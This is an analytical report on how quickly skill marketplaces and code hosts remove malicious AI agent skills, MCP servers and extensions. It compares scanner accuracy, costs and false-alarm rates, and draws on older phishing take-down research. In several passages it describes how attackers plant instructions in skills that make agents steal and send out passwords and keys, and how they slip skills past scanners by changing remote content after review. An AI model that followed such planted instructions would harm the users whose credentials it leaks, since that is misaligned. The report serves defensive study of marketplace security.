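Two later campaigns involved both skills.sh and GitHub, with very different results. The security firm Zenity Labs revealed the first at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes how attackers copied real skills under similar names and left the copies harmless while people installed them. Later, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect passwords and keys and send them back.

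Vercel and GitHub removed the skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's disclosure, the shortest response time among the documented cases. The exposure time is unknown because The Next Web doesn't give the date of the malicious change. The attackers waited for installs to accumulate, which suggests that the listings were up for a long time, but part of that time was before the change.

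One family of these skills had 1.7 million installs. This figure counts downloads, so a person who installed several skills is counted several times. It may also include installs from before the skills became malicious, and those users were at risk only if their copy later received the malicious instructions. The figure therefore can't replace $r \times T$ in the harm formula.

The second campaign, TrojanPony, was still active at the end of November. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills since July. The copies included a genuine, digitally signed updater from the text editor Notepad++. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious file from the same folder, and that file installed a password stealer. The skills otherwise worked as advertised, so users had little reason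 to suspect them.

The attacker's original account was gone by the time the security firm AIR described the campaign, but on 26 November AIR counted 487 public repositories that still contained the malware. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) divides these into 413 forks of the malicious skills, 51 repositories connected with a fake computer version of the game GTA VI, 20 hijacked repositories of real developers, and three fake AI apps. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, and it can survive after the original disappears. GitHub could delete the forks, but deleting the hijacked repositories would also destroy the developers' own work, so those need to be cleaned, which is slower.

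OchtendKrant's *A counterfeit Claude Code skill behaves like the original* (2026) reports that one of the malicious skills was also still listed on skills.sh on 29 November, with passes from three security audits. ThreatRoundup dates AIR's disclosure to 26 November and IT之家 dates it to the 27th, so the skill was still available two or three days after the public warning.

The delay doesn't necessarily mean that Vercel had become slower since August, because the circumstances differed. In August, the researchers contacted the operators and presented the findings at a major conference. This time, there is no public record of when AIR told Vercel about the listing. The 26th was also Thanksgiving in the United States, so the delay fell on a holiday weekend.

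### MCP servers and plugins

Removal dates are even scarcer for malicious MCP servers, which Liu and colleagues left out of their crawl. One fairly well-dated case is the npm package postmark-mcp, an unofficial MCP server that let agents send email through the Postmark service. On 17 September 2025, its publisher released a version with one added line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Researchers exposed it on 25 September, and the publisher then deleted the package. The malicious version was available for about eight days, but we can't measure an operator response time because the publisher removed the package.

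Removal times would be harder to measure for an MCP server that runs on the publisher's own machines. The publisher can change what the server does without releasing a new version, so neither the marketplace nor a researcher with an archive of old versions could tell when it became malicious.

Lark Agent, one of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, came with a settings file that connected the user's agent to an MCP server using the attacker's workspace. Delisting it would stop new installs from its page but wouldn't shut down the server. The same problem applies to plugins. TrojanPony also had a plugin version, which ran the updater out of sight with elevated privileges.

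### How many malicious skills there are

The largest documented count is still Antiy's 1,184 malicious skills, which is ten months old and covers only ClawHub. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 in other marketplaces. They crawled those marketplaces in January and ClawHavoc began on January 27, so the two counts probably overlap little. The combined total is about 1,340 by early February 2026, which is a minimum for the number of malicious skills ever published. Many of these skills are no longer listed.

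Later scans covered more skills. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) covers nearly 50,000 on ClawHub, and VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) is based on 35,878 skills that people had submitted to the service. Submissions aren't a random sample of any marketplace, since people may be more likely to check a skill they already distrust.

The older studies' rates are too far apart to estimate a current total. Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of the skills in their crawl as malicious, while Koi's February figure for ClawHub was 7.7%. Applied to the roughly 1.5 million skills on skills.sh, the first rate would give about 2,400 malicious skills and the second about 117,000. Neither total is reliable, because Koi was counting during a mass attack and Liu and colleagues counted only skills that misbehaved within a minute of testing.

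The low rate may be a large underestimate. Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed and found that 93% contained triggers that their test hadn't set off. If 93% of all the unconfirmed candidates were malicious, the snapshot would have contained about 4,000 malicious skills, and the marketplaces would have removed only 4% of them. The 4,000 figure is probably too high, because honest software also often contains code that runs only under certain conditions. But the 100% removal rate applies only to skills that somebody confirmed and reported.

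### Exposure and response times in 2026

| Case | Exposure time | Response time | Who removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc, main wave (Antiy) | At most 4 days for most skills | At most 4 days for most skills | ClawHub |
| Fake clawhub skill (Snyk) | Unknown, probably about a week or less | About 1 day after Snyk found it | ClawHub |
| clawdhub1 (Snyk) | Unknown, still up on 4 February | Unknown | Unknown |
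| omnicogg (Unit 42) | More than 6 weeks | More than 6 weeks after public disclosure; date of notice unknown | ClawHub |
| TradingView pair (Unit 42) | Probably less than 6 weeks | Unknown | ClawHub |
| 157 indexed skills (Liu and colleagues) | Unknown | At most 30 days for 147 | The marketplaces; GitHub's part is undocumented |
| Zenity campaign (The Next Web) | Unknown | Within 12 hours | Vercel and GitHub |
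| TrojanPony copy on skills.sh (OchtendKrant) | Unknown; campaign began in July | At least 2 days after public disclosure | Still listed on 29 November |

Most of these figures are upper or lower limits, so an average would be nearly meaningless. If public disclosure counts as notice where no other date exists, six cases have some limit on response time. The response took at most 12 hours for the Zenity campaign, three days for the fake clawhub skill (counting from Koi's disclosure), four days for ClawHavoc and 30 days for a typical skill in Liu and colleagues' set. It took at least two days for TrojanPony and six weeks for omnicogg. If the four responses with upper limits each took an hour, the median would be an hour. If each took as long as its limit allows, and TrojanPony took longer than 30 days, the median would be 17 days.

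The choice of cases is also a problem, because nearly all of them come from companies that sell security products, and these companies get more publicity from a campaign with a million installs than from a skill deleted after three downloads. Published cases therefore probably have longer exposure times than most. Their response times may be shorter than usual, because an operator has good reason to hurry when a well-known firm is about to publish. None of the cases shows how long operators take to act on a report from an ordinary user.

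These cases show that operators can act within hours or days of receiving a well-documented notice, but the omnicogg case shows that a skill can also stay listed for more than six weeks after a public warning. The cases can't support a ranking of marketplaces or an estimate of how long a typical malicious skill survives. A better estimate would require the upload, notice and delisting times of every malicious skill, including those that never made the news.

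## Why scanning leaves malicious add-ons listed

An operator can scan each add-on automatically when a publisher submits it, instead of waiting for a notice. ClawHub and skills.sh both began doing this in 2026, yet some malicious skills stayed listed for weeks. Scanners miss some malicious skills, but the harder problem is that they flag so many legitimate ones that an operator can't delist everything they flag.

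### What scanners examine and what they cost

Static scanning checks a skill's files against a set of rules without running the files. A rule might match code that reads saved passwords, or a command that downloads and runs a program. The scanner records each match as a finding with a severity, then converts the findings into a verdict, for instance by blocking any skill with a high-severity finding. Antivirus engines work similarly but mostly look for files already known to be malicious.

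Model-based scanning puts the skill's instructions and code into the prompt of a language model, which judges whether the skill's behaviour matches its description. The output is again a list of findings, each with a severity and an explanation. A model can recognise a harmful request in ordinary English that no rule would match.

Sandboxed execution has an agent use the skill and records the programs the skill starts, the tools it calls and the connections it opens. A person or another model then has to interpret the record.

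Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, ran six static and model-based scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Some results are below, with the language model in brackets where the scanner used one.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Seconds per skill | Model cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own static rules | 7% | 0% | 0.05 | None |
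| skillscan-security, static rules | 85% | 50% | 25 | None |
| Cisco's skill-scanner (Qwen3.6) | 95% | 18% | 69 | $0.0004 |
| skill-vetter (Qwen3.6) | 93% | 6% | 78 | $0.0012 |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector (GPT-5.4) | 94% | 22% | 21 | $0.16 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard (GPT-5.4) | 86% | 8% | 110 | $0.55 |

Scanning the 85,130 ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues crawled once would cost between $34 and about $47,000, depending on the scanner, and the most expensive scanner wasn't the most accurate. SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files, and scanning them all with the cheapest model-based scanner would cost about $1,600. SkillsMP runs no scanner, and the cost of computing is very unlikely to be the reason.

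No one has published what sandboxed execution costs per listing. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most accurate signal but hard to provide for a whole registry. Machine time is probably the smaller difficulty. Liu and colleagues set a limit of one minute per skill, at which their 98,380 skills would have needed 68 days on one machine, and an operator can use many machines. It's harder to devise a task that triggers whatever the skill is hiding, and a minute is often too short. Pandey and colleagues selected all 6,309 of their listings for execution without first screening them for signs of a threat, so the method is feasible for at least thousands of skills.

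### The base-rate problem

Whether an operator can act on an alert depends on how rare malicious skills are. The share of alerts that are correct is

$$P = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}$$

where $b$ is the share of skills that are malicious, $R$ is the share of malicious skills the scanner catches, and $F$ is the share of benign skills it wrongly flags.

Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, so $b$ is about 0.16%. A scanner that caught all 157 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 982 false alarms, and about six out of seven alerts would be wrong. No model-based scanner in the table has a false-positive rate near 1%. With skill-vetter's rates, the operator would get about 6,200 false alarms and 146 correct alerts. With skill-scanner's rates, it would get about 17,500 false alarms and 149 correct alerts.

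The base rate is uncertain. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills and agreed that 95 were malicious, but judged 34 benign and the rest risky or unclear. If the true number is lower than 157, an even larger share of skill-vetter's alerts is wrong. Liu and colleagues surely missed some malicious skills, but even if the true number were ten times 157, four out of five alerts would still be wrong.

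These calculations may overstate how well the scanners work. On the live ClawHub marketplace, SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of all skills. Yang and colleagues traced the largest group of false findings, 36%, to skills that handle passwords, keys or local settings for legitimate reasons. One scanner blocked a telephone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued it.

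An operator that delisted every flagged skill would remove thousands of honest publishers' work, so somebody has to check the alerts. If reviewers checked 50 a day, even the 1,139 alerts from the hypothetical 1% scanner would take them 23 days, and a malicious skill would wait more than 11 days on average. That is longer than the 200 hours of exposure in the earlier removal example, even though the scanner flagged this skill on the day it appeared.

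A stricter alert threshold shortens the review queue but lets more malicious skills through. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner, with a threshold based on the number of alerts, caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 benign ones. Yang and colleagues ran the scanner's static rules, counting only high-severity findings, and caught 36% of malicious skills while flagging 12% of benign ones. The two samples differ, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole gap. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found the same trade-off across three scanners, and those that rarely flagged benign skills caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones.

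Researchers report much better results for a few scanners, but on small samples. *SkillVetBench* (2026) describes one that caught all 78 malicious skills in its test and flagged none of the 22 benign ones. Twenty-two benign skills are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 12% of benign skills would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of 22, and it would raise nearly 12,000 false alarms on Liu and colleagues' collection.

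The scanner in *SkillMutator* (2026) caught 88% of 76 test attacks for less than half a cent per attack caught, and it raised eight unsupported alarms on 100 clean ClawHub skills. But every skill in the cost test was an attack. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, the scanner would have to read about 700 skills to catch one malicious skill, which would cost about $3 and produce about 57 false alarms. At five minutes per alert, a reviewer would need nearly five hours to check those false alarms.

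### A detector tuned for few false alarms

PyPI started a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false positives. Its maintainers had told researchers they could spend about 20 minutes a week on this work. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector designed to fit that limit. The detector counts features of a package's code, such as encoded strings and calls that run commands, and combines them into a score. The operator sets the score that triggers an alert.

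Montaruli and colleagues tested it on 91,949 releases that publishers uploaded over 37 days in spring 2025. Of these, 216 were known to be malicious. The last column is based on the assumption that a reviewer spends one minute on each alert, whether or not the alert is correct.

| False-alarm setting | False alarms | Malicious releases caught | Malicious releases missed | Review time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
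| 10% | 9,152 | 196 | 20 | 29 hours |
| 1% | 781 | 180 | 36 | 3 hours |
| 0.1% | 81 | 92 | 124 | 33 minutes |
| 0.05% | 35 | 77 | 139 | 21 minutes |

At the 0.1% setting, more than half of the alerts are correct, a much higher share than in any of the previous calculations. However, the detector misses 57% of the malicious releases. Montaruli and colleagues conclude that this setting fits within the maintainers' 20 minutes, but they count only the time spent on false alarms, about 15 minutes a week. Reviewers can't know in advance which alerts are false, so they have to check them all, which takes 33 minutes a week.

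It isn't clear that anyone could build an equally selective detector for skills. This one was trained on thousands of labelled packages whose malicious part was code, whereas the malicious part of a skill may be a paragraph of English. Benchmarks can also overstate how well a detector works in practice. At the 1% setting, an earlier version of this detector caught about 95% of the malicious packages in a standard dataset but only 69% of those in live uploads.

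Skill scanners can be improved. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the errors they had found. With GPT-5.4, its false alarms on one set of 150 benign skills fell from an average of 66 to 9, and it also missed fewer malicious skills. Nine in 150 is still a false-alarm rate of 6%, sixty times the PyPI setting.

### Add-ons that change after the check

Even a perfect scanner would have trouble with a skill that tells the agent to fetch further instructions from a website. The operator checks the files at upload, but the publisher can change the website later.

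In June 2026, AIR, the firm that later described TrojanPony, demonstrated that a skill can pass scanning and be altered afterward. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR built a skill that contained nothing harmful and pointed to an outside address, got it into a popular marketplace, and advertised it on Instagram. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, and AIR then changed the content at the address. By AIR's count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The altered version only collected email addresses. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, notes that AIR sells security products and separates AIR's claims from what public GitHub records confirm.

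The sequence of events matters more than the exact number of agents, because the scanners' verdicts were arguably correct at the time. Scanning the same files again the next day wouldn't have helped, since the files hadn't changed. Repeated scans are more useful against attackers who alter the skill itself, as in the campaign that Zenity Labs revealed in August.

An operator could refuse every skill that fetches outside content, but many legitimate skills do this. In Yang and colleagues' test, one scanner flagged a skill for using the official installation command of SDKMAN, a tool for programmers, because someone might compromise the download site. The operator could also check the linked pages regularly, but it would have to monitor websites it doesn't control for as long as the skill is listed.

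### What ClawHub added and what still got through

ClawHub began scanning with outside help within days of the ClawHavoc attack. On 2 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported that a Gemini model had analyzed more than 3,000 OpenClaw skills and found hundreds with malicious characteristics. One was a supposed Yahoo Finance tool that no antivirus engine flagged, because the file contained almost no code. The model detected instructions for users to download and run an outside program. VirusTotal offered to work with OpenClaw, and by 9 February the two had connected their systems, according to Underhill's *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (2026).

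According to OpenClaw's description at the time, ClawHub computed a digital fingerprint of each skill, looked it up in VirusTotal's database, and uploaded the skill for analysis if there was no earlier result. It automatically approved skills judged benign, blocked downloads of those judged malicious, and left suspicious ones available with a warning. It repeated the scans daily. OpenClaw warned that a harmful request written in ordinary language might not trigger any virus signature.

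OpenClaw then added its own agent to look for such requests, and by the end of May it was also running NVIDIA's SkillSpector. The resulting system, ClawScan, uses a language model to weigh the findings of VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawHub's static rules together with the skill's origin and moderation history. According to OpenClaw, this review happens before a skill is published, whereas the February scans ran in the background after publication. SkillSpector's findings can't block a skill by themselves.

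Koc and colleagues, who work at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, published results for 67,453 skills as of 31 May. ClawScan rated 206 malicious, 25,504 suspicious and 41,743 clean. The three scanners rarely agreed, and 82% of the skills flagged by at least one scanner were flagged by only one. Of the 206 skills rated malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. No scanner flagged 50 of them, so ClawScan must have relied on other evidence, such as the skill's origin. Because all of these verdicts come from a language model, they show how the system sorts skills but not how often it is right.

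The suspicious group is in effect a review queue. At five minutes per skill, reviewing its 25,504 skills would take one person about a year of full-time work. One skill in the group, a controller for Roku television devices by a known OpenClaw maintainer, had control features that its description didn't properly disclose. Another had a VirusTotal detection and signs of prompt injection (text that tries to override an agent's instructions), and was still waiting for human review. Both carry a warning that appears on 38% of the marketplace, which gives users little help in telling them apart.

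Scanners also judged some malicious skills harmless, including those described in Unit 42's *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat*. In SkillVetBench's test, VirusTotal flagged none of 19 prompt-injection skills, and ClawScan flagged three.

The harshest assessment, Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution*, concludes that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills. One reason is that an attacker can keep testing a skill against a published scanner until it passes. Another is that the cost of running models leads operators to use weaker ones that process only part of a skill. Whether an instruction is dangerous can also depend on the company where it is used. The security company wrote four openly malicious test skills and got at least one past each scanner it tried: ClawHub's, Cisco's and the three that skills.sh uses. Most of the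 test skills took less than an hour to make.

Four purpose-built skills prove that a determined attacker can get past scanners, but they don't show what share of ordinary attackers would. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that good scanners catch most existing malicious skills. They also found that in 64% to 90% of the cases where a model-based scanner let a malicious skill pass, it had identified the harmful behaviour but rated it too low or dismissed it. AI-Infra-Guard's verdict also changed at least once in three identical runs for 64% of the skills from Liu and colleagues' set.

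### The case for scanning anyway

Scanning works best against bulk uploads, because they make malicious skills more common. Koi's audit of ClawHub on 1 February found that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious. At skill-vetter's error rates, a scan that day would have produced about 317 correct alerts and 158 false ones, which reviewers could have cleared in a few days. Attackers who upload in bulk also tend to reuse text, and VirusTotal noted that the hightower6eu skills all followed a similar pattern. ClawHub now automatically bans publishers whose skills VirusTotal flags as known malware.

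A scanner also lets the operator recheck skills that are already listed. Once a researcher has identified one malicious skill, the operator can write a rule for its distinctive text and search every hosted skill for matches. At the speed of ClawHub's static rules, checking 85,130 skills would take about 71 minutes on one machine. In Liu and colleagues' set, 85 of the 157 skills shared the same 26 lines, so a single rule could have found more than half of them. Such a narrow rule rarely matches a legitimate skill, so the operator can safely act on matches without a long review.

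If PyPI had automatically held back every release that the detector flagged at the 0.1% setting, 92 malicious releases would never have been available, but 81 benign ones would have been delayed. The other 124 malicious releases would have stayed up until someone noticed and reported them.

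## Who reports an add-on and how hard they press

Whoever reports a malicious add-on has to collect evidence, find the right address and write again if nothing happens. The people the add-on harms often can't do any of this. The best measurements of how much the reporter affects removal come from an older problem, taking down criminal websites.

### Moore and Clayton's comparison

In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, Moore and Clayton (2008) compared how long different kinds of illegal website stayed online. They included phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords; fake escrow sites, which pretend to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive; and mule-recruitment sites, which hire people to pass on stolen money for a cut.

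| Content | Who sought removal | Sites | Mean lifetime (hours) | Median (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on hijacked machines, known to the imitated company | The company | 105 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Phishing on free hosting, known to the imitated company | The company | 240 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Phishing by the "rock-phish" gang | Many banks at once | 821 | 70 | 33 |
| Phishing on fast-flux networks | Usually one bank | 314 | 96 | 25.5 |
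| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 696 | 222 | 24.5 |
| Mule recruitment | Volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 308 | 188 |
| Child abuse images | Hotlines and police | 2,585 | 719 | 288 |
| Pharmacies on fast-flux networks | Apparently nobody | 82 | 1,371 | 1,404.5 |

Moore and Clayton measured a phishing site's lifetime from its earliest timestamp on any list of suspect addresses they received to the last time their monitoring system saw the fake page. A median of zero means most of the sites had gone before the system could visit them. For child abuse images, they measured from the first report to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, to the first removal. Fifty-four of those sites were still up when the data ended in April 2008, so 719 hours is a minimum.

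These measurements all start after the site went live, so they understate exposure time. They also include any delay before somebody told the host, so they can overstate how long the host took to respond.

Moore and Clayton conclude that the motivation of whoever asks for removal affects how quickly a site comes down more than the law or the attacker's technique does. No law prescribed what a phishing notice must contain, and courts almost never got involved, yet hosts usually removed phishing sites within hours of hearing about them. Child abuse images are illegal in nearly every country, but sites showing them lasted more than 150 times as long.

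The fast-flux rows compare sites that used the same technique but differed in how motivated others were to remove them. On a fast-flux network, a domain name points to several hijacked computers at once and switches to new ones as often as every 20 minutes, so the only practical way to take a site down is to have the domain registrar suspend its name. Criminals hosted both phishing sites and pharmacies this way, and the pharmacies lasted 14 times as long.

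A smaller case shows the same pattern with even less variation. In October 2007, mule recruiters imitated a real firm, the Draper Investment Company, on seven domains. All seven disappeared at the same moment, after 40 hours on average, apparently because the firm had acted. Eight days later, the same design reappeared under the name of an invented company, Cronos Investment, on sites that lasted 214 hours on average.

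### Whether motivation explains the gaps

The comparison is observational, and the categories differ in more than the reporter's motivation. Whoever runs the server can see in seconds that a bank's login page in a hidden folder on a gardening site is fraudulent. An online pharmacy looks like a shop, and a domain registrar may not know whether it is legal. Part of the 14-fold gap could therefore come from how easy it was to decide whether to remove a site. Moore and Clayton themselves argue that the rock-phish sites lasted longer because no single host or registrar saw enough of the attack to recognise it.

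The phishing figures at the top of the table also come from one company with two brands among the 600 most visited websites in the world. That company may have been unusually good at getting phishing sites removed.

Child abuse images fit the theory poorly, because the people reporting them cared a great deal. The Internet Watch Foundation sent notices directly to British hosts and expected removal within 48 hours. For sites abroad, it passed the report to the police there, and perhaps to a local hotline, and took no further action. It told Moore and Clayton that it had no authority to send take-down notices to foreign hosts. One site dating from 1999 had been reported to the authorities 20 times and was still up in 2006.

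Motivation helps, but a reporter also needs to be able to reach whoever controls the files. Moore and Clayton allow for this when they conclude that removal speed depends partly on who is responsible for sending requests. Someone who reports a skill to an indexing marketplace may have the same problem as the hotline, since the marketplace can't delete anything from GitHub.

### What a missing notice costs

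A better test compares sites with the same content and the same kind of hosting. Moore and Clayton knew of 395 phishing sites on free hosting that imitated the two brands. The 240 sites on the company's list lasted 4.3 hours on average. The other 155, which the company did not know about, lasted 114.7 hours on average and accounted for about 95% of the total hours that the 395 sites were up.

On hijacked machines, the 105 known sites lasted 3.5 hours and the 88 unknown ones about 104. (The paper's table gives 155 for the second group, but only 88 reproduces the overall mean of 49.2 hours.)

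The sites the company knew about may still have differed from the ones it didn't. A site that criminals advertise in millions of emails is more likely to reach the company's list, but it is also more likely to draw complaints from other people, so it might have disappeared quickly anyway. A bias in the other direction is that a site that stays up for weeks has more chances to get onto the list. It's hard to believe that either bias could produce a 27-fold difference, but the true effect of the company knowing about a site could be quite a bit smaller.

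Banks usually hire specialist companies to get phishing sites removed, and in later work Moore and Clayton found that these companies didn't share what they knew with each other. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a 2008 post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers, explains how this kept sites up. Company A would find a site imitating a bank that was company B's client, but A had no contract to remove it and B didn't know about it. Such sites stayed up about five days longer when B never found out and two days longer when B found out late. Clayton estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk, using a model described in the post as "rough and ready".

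Tyler Moore obtained lists from two of the larger companies, each with about 50 to 100 banks as clients. He told Harvard Magazine, in *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, that the contracted company didn't know about more than a third of the pages imitating its client banks.

In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, Moore and Clayton proposed a remedy in which each company would share its unchecked list of suspicious addresses with its competitors, and each competitor would pick out the sites that imitated its own clients. Antivirus companies had been sharing samples of malicious code in this way since the early 1990s.

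Eric Olson, a vice president of the take-down company Cyveillance, objected in a comment on the first post. Olson argued that finding phishing sites quickly takes expensive technology and staff, and that companies forced to give the results to weaker rivals would put their money into other products. The objection deserves some weight, because somebody has to pay for detection. But it is about how to reward the companies that search, and the customers who lost money during those five extra days got nothing from the secrecy. Threatpost later published a complaint that the companies were still refusing to share, along with a new finding that spam was still promoting about 60% of the phishing sites that were alive after a month, so even very late removals prevented some harm.

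Some sites never reach any reporter's list, and Moore and Clayton estimated how many by comparing two lists. If one list has $n_1$ entries, the other has $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

A researcher's spam collection mentioned 44 sites from one money-mule recruitment campaign. The volunteers knew of, or a public phishing list included, a total of 18 sites, and 14 of those also appeared in the spam. This overlap gives an estimate of about 57 sites in total (44 × 18 / 14), so the people trying to remove them knew of less than a third. Two security companies could do the same calculation with their lists of malicious skills, but the estimate would be too low if both mainly found the skills that are easy to find.

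### Malware that Chrome removed and Edge kept

Browser extension stores provide a recent example of malware that was known but never led to a notice. Many developers publish the same extension in both the Chrome Web Store and Microsoft's Edge store. Google's malware labels are public, so Microsoft or anyone else can look them up.

Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026), in *Two Heads are Better Than One*, checked what happened to the Edge versions of Chrome extensions that Google had removed for malware. They started with 6,000 pairs of extensions that the archive ChromeStats had matched by details such as name, developer and description. In 79 pairs, Google had removed the Chrome version at some point. They compared the structure of the code in the two stores, ignoring superficial differences such as variable names, then examined the closest matches by hand. They confirmed malware in 13 Edge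 extensions.

Eleven of the 13 were still available in March 2025, on average 551 days after Google removed the Chrome version. Together they had almost 134,000 users. By December 2025 Microsoft had still not detected eight of them, although the developer of one had removed its malicious code in an update. Chaudhry and colleagues reported the other seven on 16 December. Microsoft removed three that day and two the next. The paper lists the remaining two as not removed.

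One of the five was a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users". Every two days, it collected the cookies that keep a person logged in to Facebook and sent them to an outside server. Google removed the Chrome version on 29 August 2024. The Edge version stayed up for another 474 days, received two updates, and was gone on the day of the report.

The 551-day average covers only extensions that were still up at the end of the study, so it doesn't represent Edge's typical delay. In 63 pairs, Google still labeled the extension as malware, and in 26 of those the Edge version was also gone, though Microsoft doesn't publish its reasons. The study will also have missed some malware, because it matched extensions using details that developers can change. Developers of malicious extensions used less similar names across the two stores than other developers did.

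Even so, this is about as close as the field gets to comparing the same malware with and without a notice. Google's decision was public the whole time, but apparently nobody was responsible for passing it on. Google had little to gain from protecting Edge's users, and they had no reason to check another browser's store. Microsoft could have checked Google's removals itself. When somebody finally sent Microsoft evidence, it finished most of the work in a day.

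A public warning about a skill can go unused in the same way, as JFrog's disclosure of omnicogg did on ClawHub.

### What makes recipients act

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, ran a randomised experiment to measure the effect of notices on websites reported to StopBadware, a non-profit organisation, for spreading malware. For some sites they sent a detailed notice, for others a notice with minimal information, and for the rest nothing. After one day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those without any notice. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%.

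If sites became clean at a constant rate within each group, the detailed notice multiplied that rate by

$$\frac{\ln(1-0.62)}{\ln(1-0.45)} \approx 1.6.$$

This effect is useful but much smaller than 27-fold. Some of the difference probably reflects the selection problems in the phishing data. Some must come from what happened after the first message, because a take-down company with a paying client can telephone the host and keep pressing, whereas the experiment relied on email. The recipients also differed. Many hacked websites belong to people who don't know how to clean them, whereas a free hosting company can just close the account. A marketplace operator is more like the hosting company, so a good notice about a skill may have a larger effect than the experiment suggests.

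The minimal notices worked about as well as sending nothing, and a second notice from a different sender didn't help either. Repeating a complaint may work only when the first one got lost, as happened at some Dutch internet providers in a 2004 test with false copyright claims.

Who sends a report might also matter. In another randomised experiment, between December 2014 and February 2015, researchers sent 480 reports about hacked websites to hosting companies and site owners. The reports came from a private individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. Detailed reports again increased cleanup, but the researchers found no evidence that a better-known sender got better results. If they divided the reports evenly, each sender had about 160, and they could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. They also didn't test trusted-reporter schemes, in which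 the operator agrees in advance to give certain senders priority.

In *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*, Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016) studied how hosting companies responded when StopBadware sent them lists of infected addresses, more than 28,000 in total. The companies cleaned up many addresses soon after the lists arrived, but they took much longer to clean up malware that had already been up for a long time. The study had no random assignment, and the slow cases may simply have belonged to negligent site owners.

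A notice about a skill should name the file and line, give the address the skill contacts, and describe what happens when an agent runs it. Unlike most users, security researchers can write such a notice.

### Who would report a malicious skill

Phishing sites disappeared quickly because the companies they imitated wanted them removed. Many malicious skills also imitate brands, including the 85 templated skills that Liu and colleagues traced to one actor. But the researchers got those skills removed, and nothing in their account suggests that a brand owner had complained.

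A bank has stronger reasons to act than a software project does. It often has to cover its customers' losses from phishing, and customers who fear fraud stop banking online. A software project doesn't have to cover users' losses when a copy of its skill steals their passwords. Most of the real companies that money-mule recruiters imitated in 2007 also had little at stake, and they usually responded by putting a warning on their websites. The average lifetime of the sites imitating each company ranged from 237 to 721 hours, except for those imitating Draper's.

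The campaign that Zenity Labs exposed in August 2026 allows an unusually direct comparison of PyPI and skills.sh, because the same attacker used the same two brands on both. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the attacker published one malicious package on PyPI on 13 July and another on 20 July. Defenders spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills turned malicious on 11 July and stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks, until 2 August, while appearing in its list of trending skills.

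The brands were the AI tools Paperclip and Browser Use, and Zenity Labs mentions no complaint from either project. The difference was who was watching. Amazon's scanning service and an independent researcher, Kamil Mańkowski, look for malware in new PyPI packages whether or not it affects them. Both reported the first package, and Mańkowski also reported the second. The first package sent stolen passwords to the same server that the skills used, so a GitHub search for that server's address on 13 July could have found the skills 19 days before Zenity Labs did. The PyPI reporters had no particular reason to search, and nobody else seems to have done so, much as the take-down companies in 2008 did nothing for each other's clients.

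Many other malicious skills don't imitate a company. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them, or 86%, used a fake prerequisite, as the ClawHavoc skills did. Koi gives solana-wallet-tracker and youtube-summarize-pro as typical names. These describe a task, and Google is unlikely to assign staff to every skill that mentions YouTube. In Koi's example, the attackers borrowed only OpenClaw's brand, by calling the fake prerequisite openclaw-agent, so the company with a reason to complain was also the one that would receive the complaint.

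Password stealers in generic skills resemble the mule-recruitment sites, which harmed every bank whose customers lost money. No bank could be sure that removing a site would help it more than its competitors, so they all left the job to volunteers. A stolen set of developer passwords can similarly hurt a cloud provider, an employer and a code host. Each bears a small part of the loss from any one skill and would prefer that someone else search for malicious skills.

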